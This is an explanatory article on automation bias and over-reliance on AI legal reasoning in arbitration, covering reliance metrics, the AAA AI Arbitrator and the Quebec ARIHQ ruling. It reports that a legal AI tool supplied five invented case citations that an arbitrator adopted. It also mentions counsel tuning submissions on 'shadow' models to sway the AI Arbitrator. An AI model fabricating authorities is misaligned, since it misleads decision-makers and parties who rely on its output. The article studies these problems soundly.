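# Over-reliance on AI-generated legal reasoning: calibrated trust and automation bias

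## Advisory AI in legal decisions and how reliance on it is measured

Over-reliance on AI-generated legal reasoning occurs when a lawyer, judge or arbitrator accepts an incorrect legal analysis from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Under-reliance occurs when they reject a correct one. Both errors can occur only when the system is advisory, meaning that it recommends or drafts while a human keeps the authority to decide. Engineers and psychologists first studied these errors among pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and more recent experiments have examined reliance on advice from AI. In legal work, and especially in arbitration, there may be nobody with the power to correct a wrong analysis once the decision-maker has accepted it.

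### Arbitration and the finality of awards

Arbitration is a private substitute for a lawsuit. The parties to a contract, usually companies, agree that an arbitrator or a tribunal of three, rather than a judge, will settle their disputes. Each side's lawyers (its counsel) present evidence and written argument. The arbitrator then issues an award, a binding decision that courts will enforce much as they would a judgment.

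Many countries have adopted a model arbitration statute written by UNCITRAL (1985), the United Nations commission on trade law. Under its Article 34, the losing party can challenge an award only by asking a court to set it aside, or annul it. The party must rely on one of a short list of grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a lack of proper notice, and a mistake about the law is not among them. Bantekas, Ortolani and colleagues (2020), in *Article 34*, trace the restriction to the statute's pro-arbitration purpose, which confines judicial review to a few well-defined situations.

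The United States has a similar rule. The federal statute, which OpenJurist's *9 USC 10* reproduces, lets a court vacate an award for corruption, fraud, evident partiality or misconduct in the hearing, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. In *Hall Street v. Mattel*, the parties had agreed that a court could also review the award for legal error. According to FindLaw's case summary, the arbitrator first decided for Mattel, a district court vacated that award for legal error, and the arbitrator then decided for Hall Street. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the statutory grounds are exclusive, so parties cannot add to them by agreement. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards* explains that the Court saw no basis for stretching a list of extreme misconduct to cover "just any legal error".

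English law is more generous and allows appeals on points of law unless the parties have excluded them. Few challenges of any kind succeed. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (2026) counts 73 appeals on points of law in the year, 48 challenges for serious irregularity and 21 to the tribunal's jurisdiction, with a success rate that "remains low". Hicks's *Statistics for Arbitration Act applications & two successful challenges under Section 68* (2026) reports that one of the jurisdiction challenges had succeeded and 12 still awaited a decision. 39 Essex Chambers' *Arbitration Act 1996* puts the success rate of jurisdiction and irregularity challenges at around 5% over a number of years. So if an arbitrator adopts a wrong analysis from an AI system or rejects a correct one, the losing party usually cannot get the award overturned.

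### What AI-generated legal reasoning looks like

In a hypothetical dispute, a construction contract bars any claim unless the contractor gives notice within 28 days. The contractor gave notice on day 30 and points to an email in which the employer's project manager wrote that a short delay would not matter. An advisory system could produce a research memo, which collects the statutes and cases on notice clauses and on waiver (the giving up of a contractual right). It could produce an issue analysis, which argues for an answer to one question, here whether the email waived the deadline. Or it could produce a draft award that sets out the facts, rules on every issue and states who owes what, ready for the arbitrator's signature. All three justify their conclusions with reasons written in ordinary language.

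A formal proof instead begins with formalization, in which a person or the system itself translates the clause and the facts into a logical language. The rule might become "the claim survives only if notice came within 28 days or the employer waived the deadline", and the facts might become "notice came on day 30, and the employer did not waive the deadline". It follows that the claim fails, and a computer program checks every step of the derivation. The program does not check whether "did not waive" is a fair reading of the email. A reader who forgets this can over-rely on a proof even when its logic is correct.

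These products differ in how much time and effort a reader needs to check whether the output is right. Looking up a cited case takes minutes. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that finding a case the memo left out is harder, because nothing in the text marks the gap and the reader can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

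*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of work on pilots, plant operators and other users of machines, is the source of the distinction between trust and reliance that most later research uses. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and reliance as the behaviour of using the machine's output. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it. Whether a person acts on that intention can also depend on workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching the machine on.

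Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank's adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best choice. Similarly, an arbitrator with a low opinion of a drafting tool may adopt its text anyway the night before a deadline. Another may think highly of the tool but strike out its draft ruling on waiver after reading the relevant email herself.

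The older literature on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See open with an example of each. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and gave up much of the benefit.

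Automation bias is a narrower idea than over-reliance. It is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deference to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Over-reliance is a result that automation bias can produce, but it can also arise in other ways, as when an arbitrator reads and weighs the whole record and is then persuaded by a bad AI-generated argument. Automation bias can also occur without over-reliance, for example when an arbitrator signs a draft unread and the draft happens to be correct.

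The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an error of commission, the arbitrator follows wrong advice, such as a ruling that the email waived nothing. In an error of omission, the arbitrator overlooks waiver because the draft never raises it. Williams uses the same terms for faults in the text itself, such as a fabricated citation (commission) or a missing authority (omission). Errors of omission are harder to study because asking participants about waiver alerts them to it.

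### Calibration

Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse.

They add that well-judged trust also needs resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A lawyer who rates every research tool between six and seven out of ten, whether it is excellent or hopeless, has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of questions about limitation periods and 65% of questions about damages, and an arbitrator asks it equal numbers of each. She learns that it is right about 80% of the time and trusts it to that degree on every question. Her trust matches the tool's average accuracy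 but is too low for limitation questions and too high for damages questions. Calibrated trust therefore has to match the tool's reliability on the task at hand.

Williams applies this to a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and now has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. The lawyer then uses a tool tuned to one state's law to draft filings for another state. Her good experience may not carry over, and she may not notice that the task has changed. A model's performance can also shift within a single named version. American professional guidance now expects lawyers to verify output in proportion to the tool and task. To do that, they would need error rates for each task and some idea of how severe and how detectable the errors are. Williams finds no such body of evidence for legal AI.

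Even an arbitrator whose trust in a system is perfectly calibrated, and who knows that it is right on 90% of issues of a given kind, does not know which 10% it gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is always to follow whichever of the two, person or machine, is right more often. If the errors do have a pattern, a person may learn to spot them, and the two together can beat either alone. Appropriate reliance, which means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output case by case, depends on this ability to spot errors.

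### Two measures and a worked example

Schemmer and colleagues measure that ability with a procedure borrowed from research on human advice. A participant decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether a participant who ends up agreeing with the machine changed her mind or already agreed. The two measures use only cases in which the participant's first answer is right and the machine's advice is wrong, or the reverse.

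Relative AI reliance is the proportion of cases in which a person ends up right when their first view was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion in which they end up right when their first view was right and the advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance.

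A hypothetical tribunal must decide 100 yes-or-no issues. Its first view is right on 80 of them, and the AI system is right on 90. Where the two agree, the tribunal keeps its first view.

| Tribunal's first view | AI advice | Issues | What the tribunal does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 | Keeps its view | 74 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | Switches on 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | Holds firm on 3 | 3 |
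| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Keeps its view | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 89 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/16, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 3/6, or 0.50. The advice helped the tribunal, whose score rose from 80 to 89 because it gained 12 issues by switching to correct advice and lost 3 by switching to incorrect advice. That is still one less than the AI system would have scored alone.

Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition. Compared with the AI alone, human involvement gains an issue each time the person holds firm against wrong advice and loses one each time the person turns down right advice. The pair beats the AI only if

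relative self-reliance × (cases with a right first view and wrong advice) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (cases with a wrong first view and right advice).

Here the left side is 0.50 × 6 = 3 and the right side is 0.25 × 16 = 4, so the tribunal falls short by one. One more good decision of either kind would produce a tie at 90. The two rates also carry different weight, because the tribunal has 16 chances to go wrong by stubbornness and only 6 to go wrong by credulity. A tribunal that worries only about being misled is therefore guarding against the smaller risk. With a weaker AI system or a stronger tribunal, credulity would be the larger risk.

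Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for human-AI pairs that outperform both members working alone, which this tribunal does not. That is a standard of performance, and they acknowledge that an ethical standard might differ. A tribunal that signed every draft unread would score 90, higher than the one in the example, but the parties did not appoint it to do that. Schemmer and colleagues also insist on a moral difference between the 3 issues where the AI's advice led the tribunal to abandon a correct view and the 4 where the tribunal would have been wrong anyway.

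Working through a problem before seeing the advice may change how people read it. Committing to a first answer may reduce over-reliance, but it may also anchor people to that answer and so lower relative AI reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore treat their measures as an approximation of behaviour outside the laboratory. For example, an arbitrator who reads the draft award before forming a view has no first answer to compare with the final decision.

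### Why agreement rates and trust scores fall short

A law firm or arbitral institution that wanted to monitor its users would probably count how often they accept the system's output, because the software records it. In the example, that rate is 93%, made up of the 78 issues on which the tribunal and the system agreed from the start and the 15 on which the tribunal switched to the system's view. The rate is hard to interpret because other tribunals, given the same issues, first views and advice, could also reach 93% while making much better or much worse decisions.

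| Tribunal | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement with AI | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: switches rightly on 12, wrongly on 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 93% | 89 |
| Discerning: switches rightly on 15, wrongly on 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 93% | 95 |
| Undiscerning: switches rightly on 9, wrongly on 6 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 93% | 83 |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 90 |
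| Ignores the AI | 0.00 | 1.00 | 78% | 80 |

A tribunal with perfect judgment about when to switch would agree with the system on 94% of the issues and score 96. Its agreement rate would be almost the same as that of the tribunal in the example, though it would get seven more issues right. The agreement rate counts good and bad switches alike, and most agreement comes from cases where the advice changed nothing.

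The final score is more informative, but it can still hide that one error has been traded for the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the advice, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

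Trust questionnaires have a different weakness. They measure an attitude, and people who trust a system more are more likely to accept its advice whether it is good or bad. Schemmer and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 200 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong half the time, and at the end rated the AI on four seven-point statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Higher trust was associated with higher relative AI reliance (more acceptance of right advice) and lower relative self-reliance (more acceptance of wrong advice), though both effects were small. Participants who saw the advice without explanations switched to right advice in only about 30% of cases and kept their own answer against wrong advice in about 72%, so under-reliance was the larger problem in that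 group.

Self-reported reliance on AI is not a very good predictor even of how often people accept its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, which means that self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in acceptance. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it invented facts and reasoned shallowly, but they still relied on it heavily, for social rather than intellectual reasons. A lawyer's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that she checks its output.

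Questionnaires can be useful for studying calibrated trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, notes that scores on a 12-item trust scale and its three-item short form both change when experimenters change how trustworthy a system is, as a study of calibration requires. But it concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment.

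### What studies in fact measure

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two databases for experiments on human decisions with AI advice and narrowed 729 results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Ten of the 22 take what they call the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. Their vocabulary can mislead, because they use "beneficial over-reliance" to describe a person abandoning a mistaken view for the system's correct one.

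The most common measure is the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 studies report. Thirteen report over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, an imbalance that Raees and Papangelis criticize. Ten report relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight count agreement with the AI and eight count switches. Twenty add self-reports, most often of confidence, although the review finds that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate. Because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, the wider literature probably contains even less evidence on how well people distinguish good advice from bad.

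Studies that use the same term may also calculate it differently. On the traditional view, over-reliance in the example is 70%, because the tribunal accepted the system's advice on 7 of the 10 issues where that advice was wrong: 3 on which it gave way to the system and 4 on which it had already made the same mistake. The measure of Schemmer and colleagues gives 50%, because the tribunal gave way on 3 of 6 issues. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 3 issues by all 22 initial disagreements, giving 14%. Under-reliance likewise depends on the measure, ranging from 4 in 90 to 4 in 16. All these figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the denominators to compare over-reliance rates across experiments.

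The review also gives reasons for caution about applying the results to arbitration. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers, and seven used simulated AI systems. The tasks included hotel reviews, bird photographs, loan approvals, medical diagnosis and the prediction of reoffending, but not the analysis of a legal dispute. Nearly all had a known right answer and asked for a single choice. Legal questions often have no such answer. Williams observes that what counts as correct can depend on jurisdiction, doctrine and even a party's strategy, so an experimenter has to pick issues on which lawyers agree or choose whose answer will count. A draft award also contains many rulings, and an arbitrator may keep most, rewrite one and add another that the system missed. Raees and Papangelis count such open-ended output among the areas that research on appropriate reliance has barely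 explored.

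## How arbitrators and counsel use AI reasoning and respond to it

Most of the evidence on how arbitration professionals use AI comes from institutional rules, opinion surveys and lawsuits rather than experiments. It shows where in a case a human can check the system's reasoning, and how one court reacted when an arbitrator had not checked it. It does not measure how often arbitrators accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

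### The AI Arbitrator from filing to draft award

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US provider of arbitration services, launched the AI Arbitrator, an advisory system that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review and sign. At launch, the AAA limited it to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this excludes any case that depends on a witness's credibility. The system handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California, according to the AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

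Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes ahead on the system only if both sides agree. The claimant pays $2,500 and files a short overview of the dispute, the sum it wants and the arbitration agreement. The respondent has ten business days to agree and answer. The claimant then makes its full submission, the respondent answers it and the claimant replies, with ten business days for each step. Neither the AI system nor the human arbitrator considers argument or evidence outside these submissions.

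The system extracts each party's claims and summarizes its evidence and legal authorities, and the parties review the summaries and comment on them. In its launch statement, the American Arbitration Association calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". In the hypothetical construction dispute, the contractor could complain at this stage that the summary leaves out the project manager's email. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* confirms that parties never see the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch mistakes in its legal reasoning. If the draft misreads the email, the contractor cannot find out until it reads the signed award. Under the rules it then has ten business days to ask for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator may not revisit the decision itself.

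The AI system also selects that arbitrator from the Association's roster. The arbitrator must disclose possible conflicts, and a party may object on grounds such as bias or a lack of diligence. According to the law firm Dechert, the arbitrator is specially trained to use the tool, considers the case summary and the parties' feedback, and then directs the system to generate a legal analysis and a draft award.

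### What the human arbitrator sees and may change

The American Arbitration Association's release notes partly describe the screens an arbitrator uses. One page shows the case highlights, including the summary. A timeline lists dated events with citations to the evidence, and an AI assistant answers questions about individual documents. On another screen, the arbitrator reads the system's analysis of the key issues, which she can edit and have the system regenerate. She must give feedback on those issues before moving on to the amounts. The resulting draft award contains brief reasons and may cover damages, lawyers' fees and costs.

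The rules let the arbitrator approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, but they do not require her to write down her own view of an issue before she reads the system's. If she follows the screens in order, she will read the claim that the email waived nothing before she has decided what the email means. The compulsory feedback makes it hard to sign an award without opening the analysis, but it does not require her to open the email.

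The software can also mislead the arbitrator about what is in the file. In July 2026, its known faults included a highlights page that might wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. The case summary or the issue analysis could also fail to appear. A missing summary is easy to notice, but an arbitrator who believes the false notice has no reason to look for the statement and could commit an error of omission. The Association invites users who encounter these faults to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything.

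She also works to a tight timetable, with the award due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback. According to the Association's question-and-answer page, the AI arbitrator cut the time to a decision by 20–25% and the cost by at least 35% in early tests on documents-only construction cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives the Association's more ambitious estimate, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45. More thorough checking reduces the time saved, and Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* raises the question of how an arbitrator can police the output of such a tool and still save the time it promises.

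In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, its technology chief, Diana Didia, makes the opposing argument that human decision-makers suffer from fatigue, bias and time pressure, whereas an AI system can read every line and check that the reasoning is consistent. If she is right, an arbitrator who overrides the AI's draft too readily will make awards worse. Didia distinguishes tools that only summarize documents from the AI Arbitrator, which proposes outcomes that the human "must validate", and says that its design should invite arbitrators to question and override it. She also describes the summaries that parties see as "trust mechanisms". The summaries may well raise trust, but an accurate summary of a party's argument is poor evidence that the system will judge the argument correctly.

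It is unknown whether arbitrators override the system. The Association's rules, release notes and articles don't report how often or how heavily arbitrators alter drafts. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had produced no award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent, so at first there were no alterations to count. Any future alteration rate would be as ambiguous as other agreement rates unless someone also checked the drafts separately. Didia says the Association scores the system's performance continuously, so it may be able to do that check itself.

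Counsel can adapt to the system too. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a separate product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, expects advocates to learn to write submissions that persuade AI models, and to test them on "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator. If this works, the system's errors will tend to favour the side with the better testing tools, and the arbitrator will receive those errors in a draft that looks neutral.

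### What arbitration professionals say about AI

Few arbitrators seem to use AI so far. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* puts the share at 13%, compared with 31% of lawyers in a 2025 survey by the American Bar Association. A quarter of the arbitrators expressed at least some openness to AI tools. The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025), a body of labour arbitrators, lists lack of awareness (41%), scepticism about the benefits (36%) and worries about privacy (31%) among the barriers to use. Of those who used generative AI in their practice, 92% had used it in arbitration and 22% in mediation. These percentages cover everything from summarizing a transcript to drafting a ruling, so they don't show how many arbitrators let AI reason for them.

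In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, published a survey of arbitration professionals. The Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports the main result, that people who regularly use AI say they trust it significantly more than people who do not. This difference between two groups at one time does not establish the title's claim that trust grows with experience, because people who already trusted AI were probably more likely to start using it. Both sponsors sell AI products to the profession.

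Even if experience does raise trust, that trust may not be calibrated. Suppose an arbitrator uses a research tool on 100 issues and it is right on 90. She spots two of the ten errors, perhaps because they were absurd, and misses the rest. The tool therefore seems to her to have been right on 98 issues, and if she trusts it to that degree, she trusts it too much. Another hundred issues will make her more confident in her estimate but won't correct it. Judges learn about some of their mistakes from appeal courts, but an arbitrator rarely hears about hers because courts seldom review the merits of an award.

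The survey result is equally consistent with non-users trusting AI too little. Someone who has never tried a tool that is right 90% of the time may assume it is useless, and a few months of use would then bring her trust closer to the tool's actual accuracy. Only comparing each group's trust with that accuracy could show which group is better calibrated.

The 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case sought views from in-house counsel, arbitrators, private practitioners, institutions, academics, tribunal secretaries, experts and funders, and breaks down some results by role and region. It is a good guide to opinion across the field, but despite its broader sample, it still measures attitudes rather than reliance.

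### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court's April 2026 judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* gives a rare view of what an arbitrator did. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes it as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning. As in the hypothetical construction dispute, the central issue was a missed deadline.

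Centre de Santé Osman housed adults on behalf of a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when it said it had places available but received no payment. A 2018 national agreement between its trade association, ARIHQ, and the health ministry gave providers 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. Only the written consent of both the authority and ARIHQ could extend that deadline. On 3 November 2021, the authority confirmed its refusal to pay. Counted from then, the 90 days ended on 1 February 2022. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years late.

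The authority asked the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim without a full hearing. He did so in an award of 8 August 2025, after half a day of argument. Osman and ARIHQ had relied on article 2884 of Quebec's Civil Code, which forbids parties to agree on a limitation period (the time allowed for bringing a claim) other than the one set by law, here three years. Jeanniot held that the 90-day clause did not change the limitation period. He treated it as a forfeiture clause, under which a party loses its right if it misses a deadline, and said courts accepted such clauses when they were clear and negotiated. He cited five legal authorities for this analysis.

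| Authority cited in the award | What the award used it for | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article under the name of Frédéric Bachand | Courts must not confuse limitation with forfeiture | Untraceable |
| *Ville de Montréal*, Court of Appeal, 2005 | Clear and reasonable forfeiture clauses are valid | No such decision; the citation number belongs to another case |
| *Groleau*, Superior Court, 2011 | Contractual forfeiture is lawful and distinct from limitation | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
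| *Tremblay*, Court of Appeal, 2002 | A forfeiture clause is not a statutory limitation period | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
| *CHU Ste-Justine*, arbitral award, 2018 | An arbitrator accepted a contractual limit of 30 days | No such award; a real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code |

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued first that it offended public policy by enforcing a forbidden limitation period. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because Quebec courts may not review the merits of an award, and even a mistake about a public-policy statute does not justify annulling one unless the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles. He added that the outcome was unobjectionable, because in 2012 the Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract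 against the same challenge.

The second ground succeeded. Quebec's procedural code lets a court annul an award if the arbitration did not follow the applicable procedure, and the applicants argued that an arbitrator who hands part of the decision to an AI tool has not followed it. The authority objected that the code does not list the use of AI among the grounds, and that only an expert could establish that Jeanniot had used it. Sheehan agreed with the first point but did not think it settled the matter. He decided the second on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. The five references were the only authorities that supported the arbitrator's own analysis, since the others in the award appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded from this that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. On 22 April 2026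 he annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The ruling allowed Osman to argue about the deadline again but did not award Osman any money.

Jeanniot has described his use of AI differently. In a statement to Global Arbitration Review, which Mayer Brown quotes, he said he drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, without intending to change the substance. He did not check them, having "relied in good faith on the integrity and reliability of the service used". If his account is accurate, he delegated less than the court inferred, because he reached his own view of the clause and over-relied on the tool only for supporting authorities.

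Part of the judgment answers that defence. Sheehan quotes the Court of Appeal's observation that people who decide cases often find that a first impression is wrong when they try to give reasons for it. An arbitrator who settles on a conclusion and then has a tool find authorities for it loses that test, because the tool may produce support even if none exists.

The judgment is less convincing about the effect on the outcome. Sheehan held that the breach had probably had a significant impact on the result, because the invented decisions were central to the reasoning and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Checking might have changed the result, since another arbitrator had reached a different one on the same question. But a diligent search might equally have led Jeanniot to the real 2012 decision and so to the same conclusion. Although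 the cases the system cited did not exist, the legal conclusion they supported may have been right, so an experiment that scored only final decisions might have recorded no error.

### Assistance and delegation

The Quebec Superior Court compared AI with the human help that decision-makers have always had, and did not forbid arbitrators to use it. An arbitrator may use researchers and clerks, get help with translation or citations, draw on notes prepared by counsel, and consult colleagues. Others may also take part in the drafting, provided that the arbitrator remains responsible for the text and nobody could fairly conclude that someone else had taken over writing the reasons. The court relied for this last condition on *Khan*, a 1992 Ontario decision about a disciplinary tribunal.

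Sheehan draws the line at using AI to write an arbitrator's reasons, and he gives several arguments for this. The parties chose this arbitrator from a list of ten names for his experience and judgment. Writing reasons improves decisions. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret so that an award reflects only their own opinion. He fears that public confidence will suffer if people believe a machine decided their case. The Canadian Judicial Council already forbids judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, and Sheehan considers AI more dangerous for decision-makers than for counsel.

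He also accepts that an award may survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. In each case the court must weigh the nature of the breach, the harm to the integrity of the procedure and the effect on the award. According to Gowling WLG, a Canadian law firm, the court found delegation because every authority in the arbitrator's analysis was invented or irrelevant. An award with two invented cases and three real ones would be harder to assess, and the judgment contains no formula for it.

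The rule against delegation protects the parties' right to a particular person's judgment, whether or not that judgment is good. An arbitrator who signs a correct draft unread therefore breaks the rule without over-relying on the system. An arbitrator can also over-rely on a system while complying with the rule.

American courts have yet to decide whether an arbitrator's use of AI is grounds for overturning an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a losing party accused an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's roster of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute and of consolidating claims without consent. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the ChatGPT accusation, Bloomberg Government reports. The court lacked jurisdiction because the petition raised no question of federal law and the sum at stake was below the $75,000 threshold. David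 Horton, a law professor quoted in the same article, doubts that an invented citation alone "would be enough" to overturn an award on the federal statute's narrow grounds.

### Proving over-reliance without invented citations

The applicants in Quebec were lucky to have evidence that was easy to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can establish that a case does not exist, and a string of such cases is hard to explain without AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how one would detect too much reliance on AI without such obvious signs, and often the losing party could not.

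Suppose that two arbitrators receive the same draft ruling that the project manager's email waived nothing. One reads the email and the contract, considers the contractor's argument and decides that the draft is right. The other signs without reading anything. Their awards are identical, so if the draft is wrong, both awards are wrong. In that case, the first arbitrator has made an honest mistake that no court will correct. Only the second has arguably failed to do her job, and the evidence of that is what she did before signing.

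The secrecy of deliberations protects most of that evidence, and the American Arbitration Association's rules for AI-led cases add further obstacles. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any Association employee as a witness in a related lawsuit. They may request copies of case documents, but only those the Association does not consider privileged or confidential, and they never see the draft they would want to compare with the award. The Association's platform might well hold a record of what the arbitrator opened and changed, but a losing party would probably struggle to obtain it.

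An award's style is weak evidence that the arbitrator relied on AI for the reasoning. An award that reads like machine prose may come from an arbitrator who used AI only to polish her sentences, which the Quebec judgment would probably allow. Contradictions within the reasoning are stronger evidence. Mayer Brown suggests that they, like invented authorities, might be enough proof on their own, but arbitrators also contradict themselves without using AI.

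Better technology could make uncritical reliance even harder to detect. According to Didia, the AI Arbitrator draws on a defined body of material and retrieves sources before it reasons from them, which should make invented cases rarer. The remaining errors would be misreadings of real cases, neglected evidence and poor judgments about what matters. An arbitrator could rely on such a system as uncritically as Jeanniot relied on his without a database search revealing it.

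### Enforcement under the New York Convention

International arbitration awards often have to be enforced outside the country where the arbitration took place. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in its member states to enforce these awards unless a ground in Article V applies. The most relevant grounds here are Article V(1)(d), which covers a tribunal or procedure that departs from what the parties agreed, and Article V(2)(b), which covers awards that conflict with the public policy of the enforcing state.

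*ARIHQ* was a domestic case, but the Kluwer Arbitration Blog post *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the provision the Quebec court applied closely resembles Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention and the corresponding provision of the UNCITRAL Model Law. Foreign courts may therefore find the decision persuasive. Most of them refuse enforcement on this ground only if the defect was substantial or affected the outcome, and some require proof that the result would have been different. Under that last test, the Quebec applicants might have lost, because real authority supported the arbitrator's conclusion.

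In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026), three specialists disagree about AI-drafted awards. Federico Ast, founder of the online dispute-resolution company Kleros, objects to them only if the parties are deceived. In his view, a signature implies that the arbitrator has thought about the award. If she has merely signed the AI system's output, the parties have not received what they agreed to, and a court could refuse enforcement under Article V(1)(d), just as it could if she had given the case to an intern.

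Sophie Nappert, an arbitrator in London, doubts that machine-made reasons are reasons. She argues that legal reasoning depends on knowledge, and that knowledge has always required someone who knows. She sees a valid argument that the Convention assumes an award contains a human element, which AI may enhance but not replace. Ast replies, in effect, that courts should judge the integrity of the reasoning and ignore its origin. On this view, an unsupported reason is equally bad whether a senior partner or a language model wrote it, and a ban on machine authorship would be unworkable now that every word processor offers AI drafting.

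Pietro Ortolani, a professor at Radboud University, looks to existing law on tribunal secretaries, who help arbitrators with research and drafting. National courts differ on how much a secretary may do, and the threshold for refusing enforcement is very high. He does not rule out that wholesale delegation to a machine could meet that threshold in some countries, so enforcement would depend largely on what the arbitrator did when reviewing the draft. The law at the place of arbitration also matters. The Convention does not expressly require a human arbitrator, but Dutch law does, and Mayer Brown notes that French law does too. A court in either country could set aside an award that a machine had in substance decided, and other countries could then refuse to enforce it.

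All three accept that the parties' consent matters a great deal but has limits. Nappert thinks it can cure procedural defects but not a conflict with public policy. Ast would respect the informed consent of sophisticated parties and reserve the public-policy exception for people who could not understand what they were accepting. Ortolani adds that the European Union's AI Act may forbid parties from handing the whole decision to a machine, even if they agree to it.

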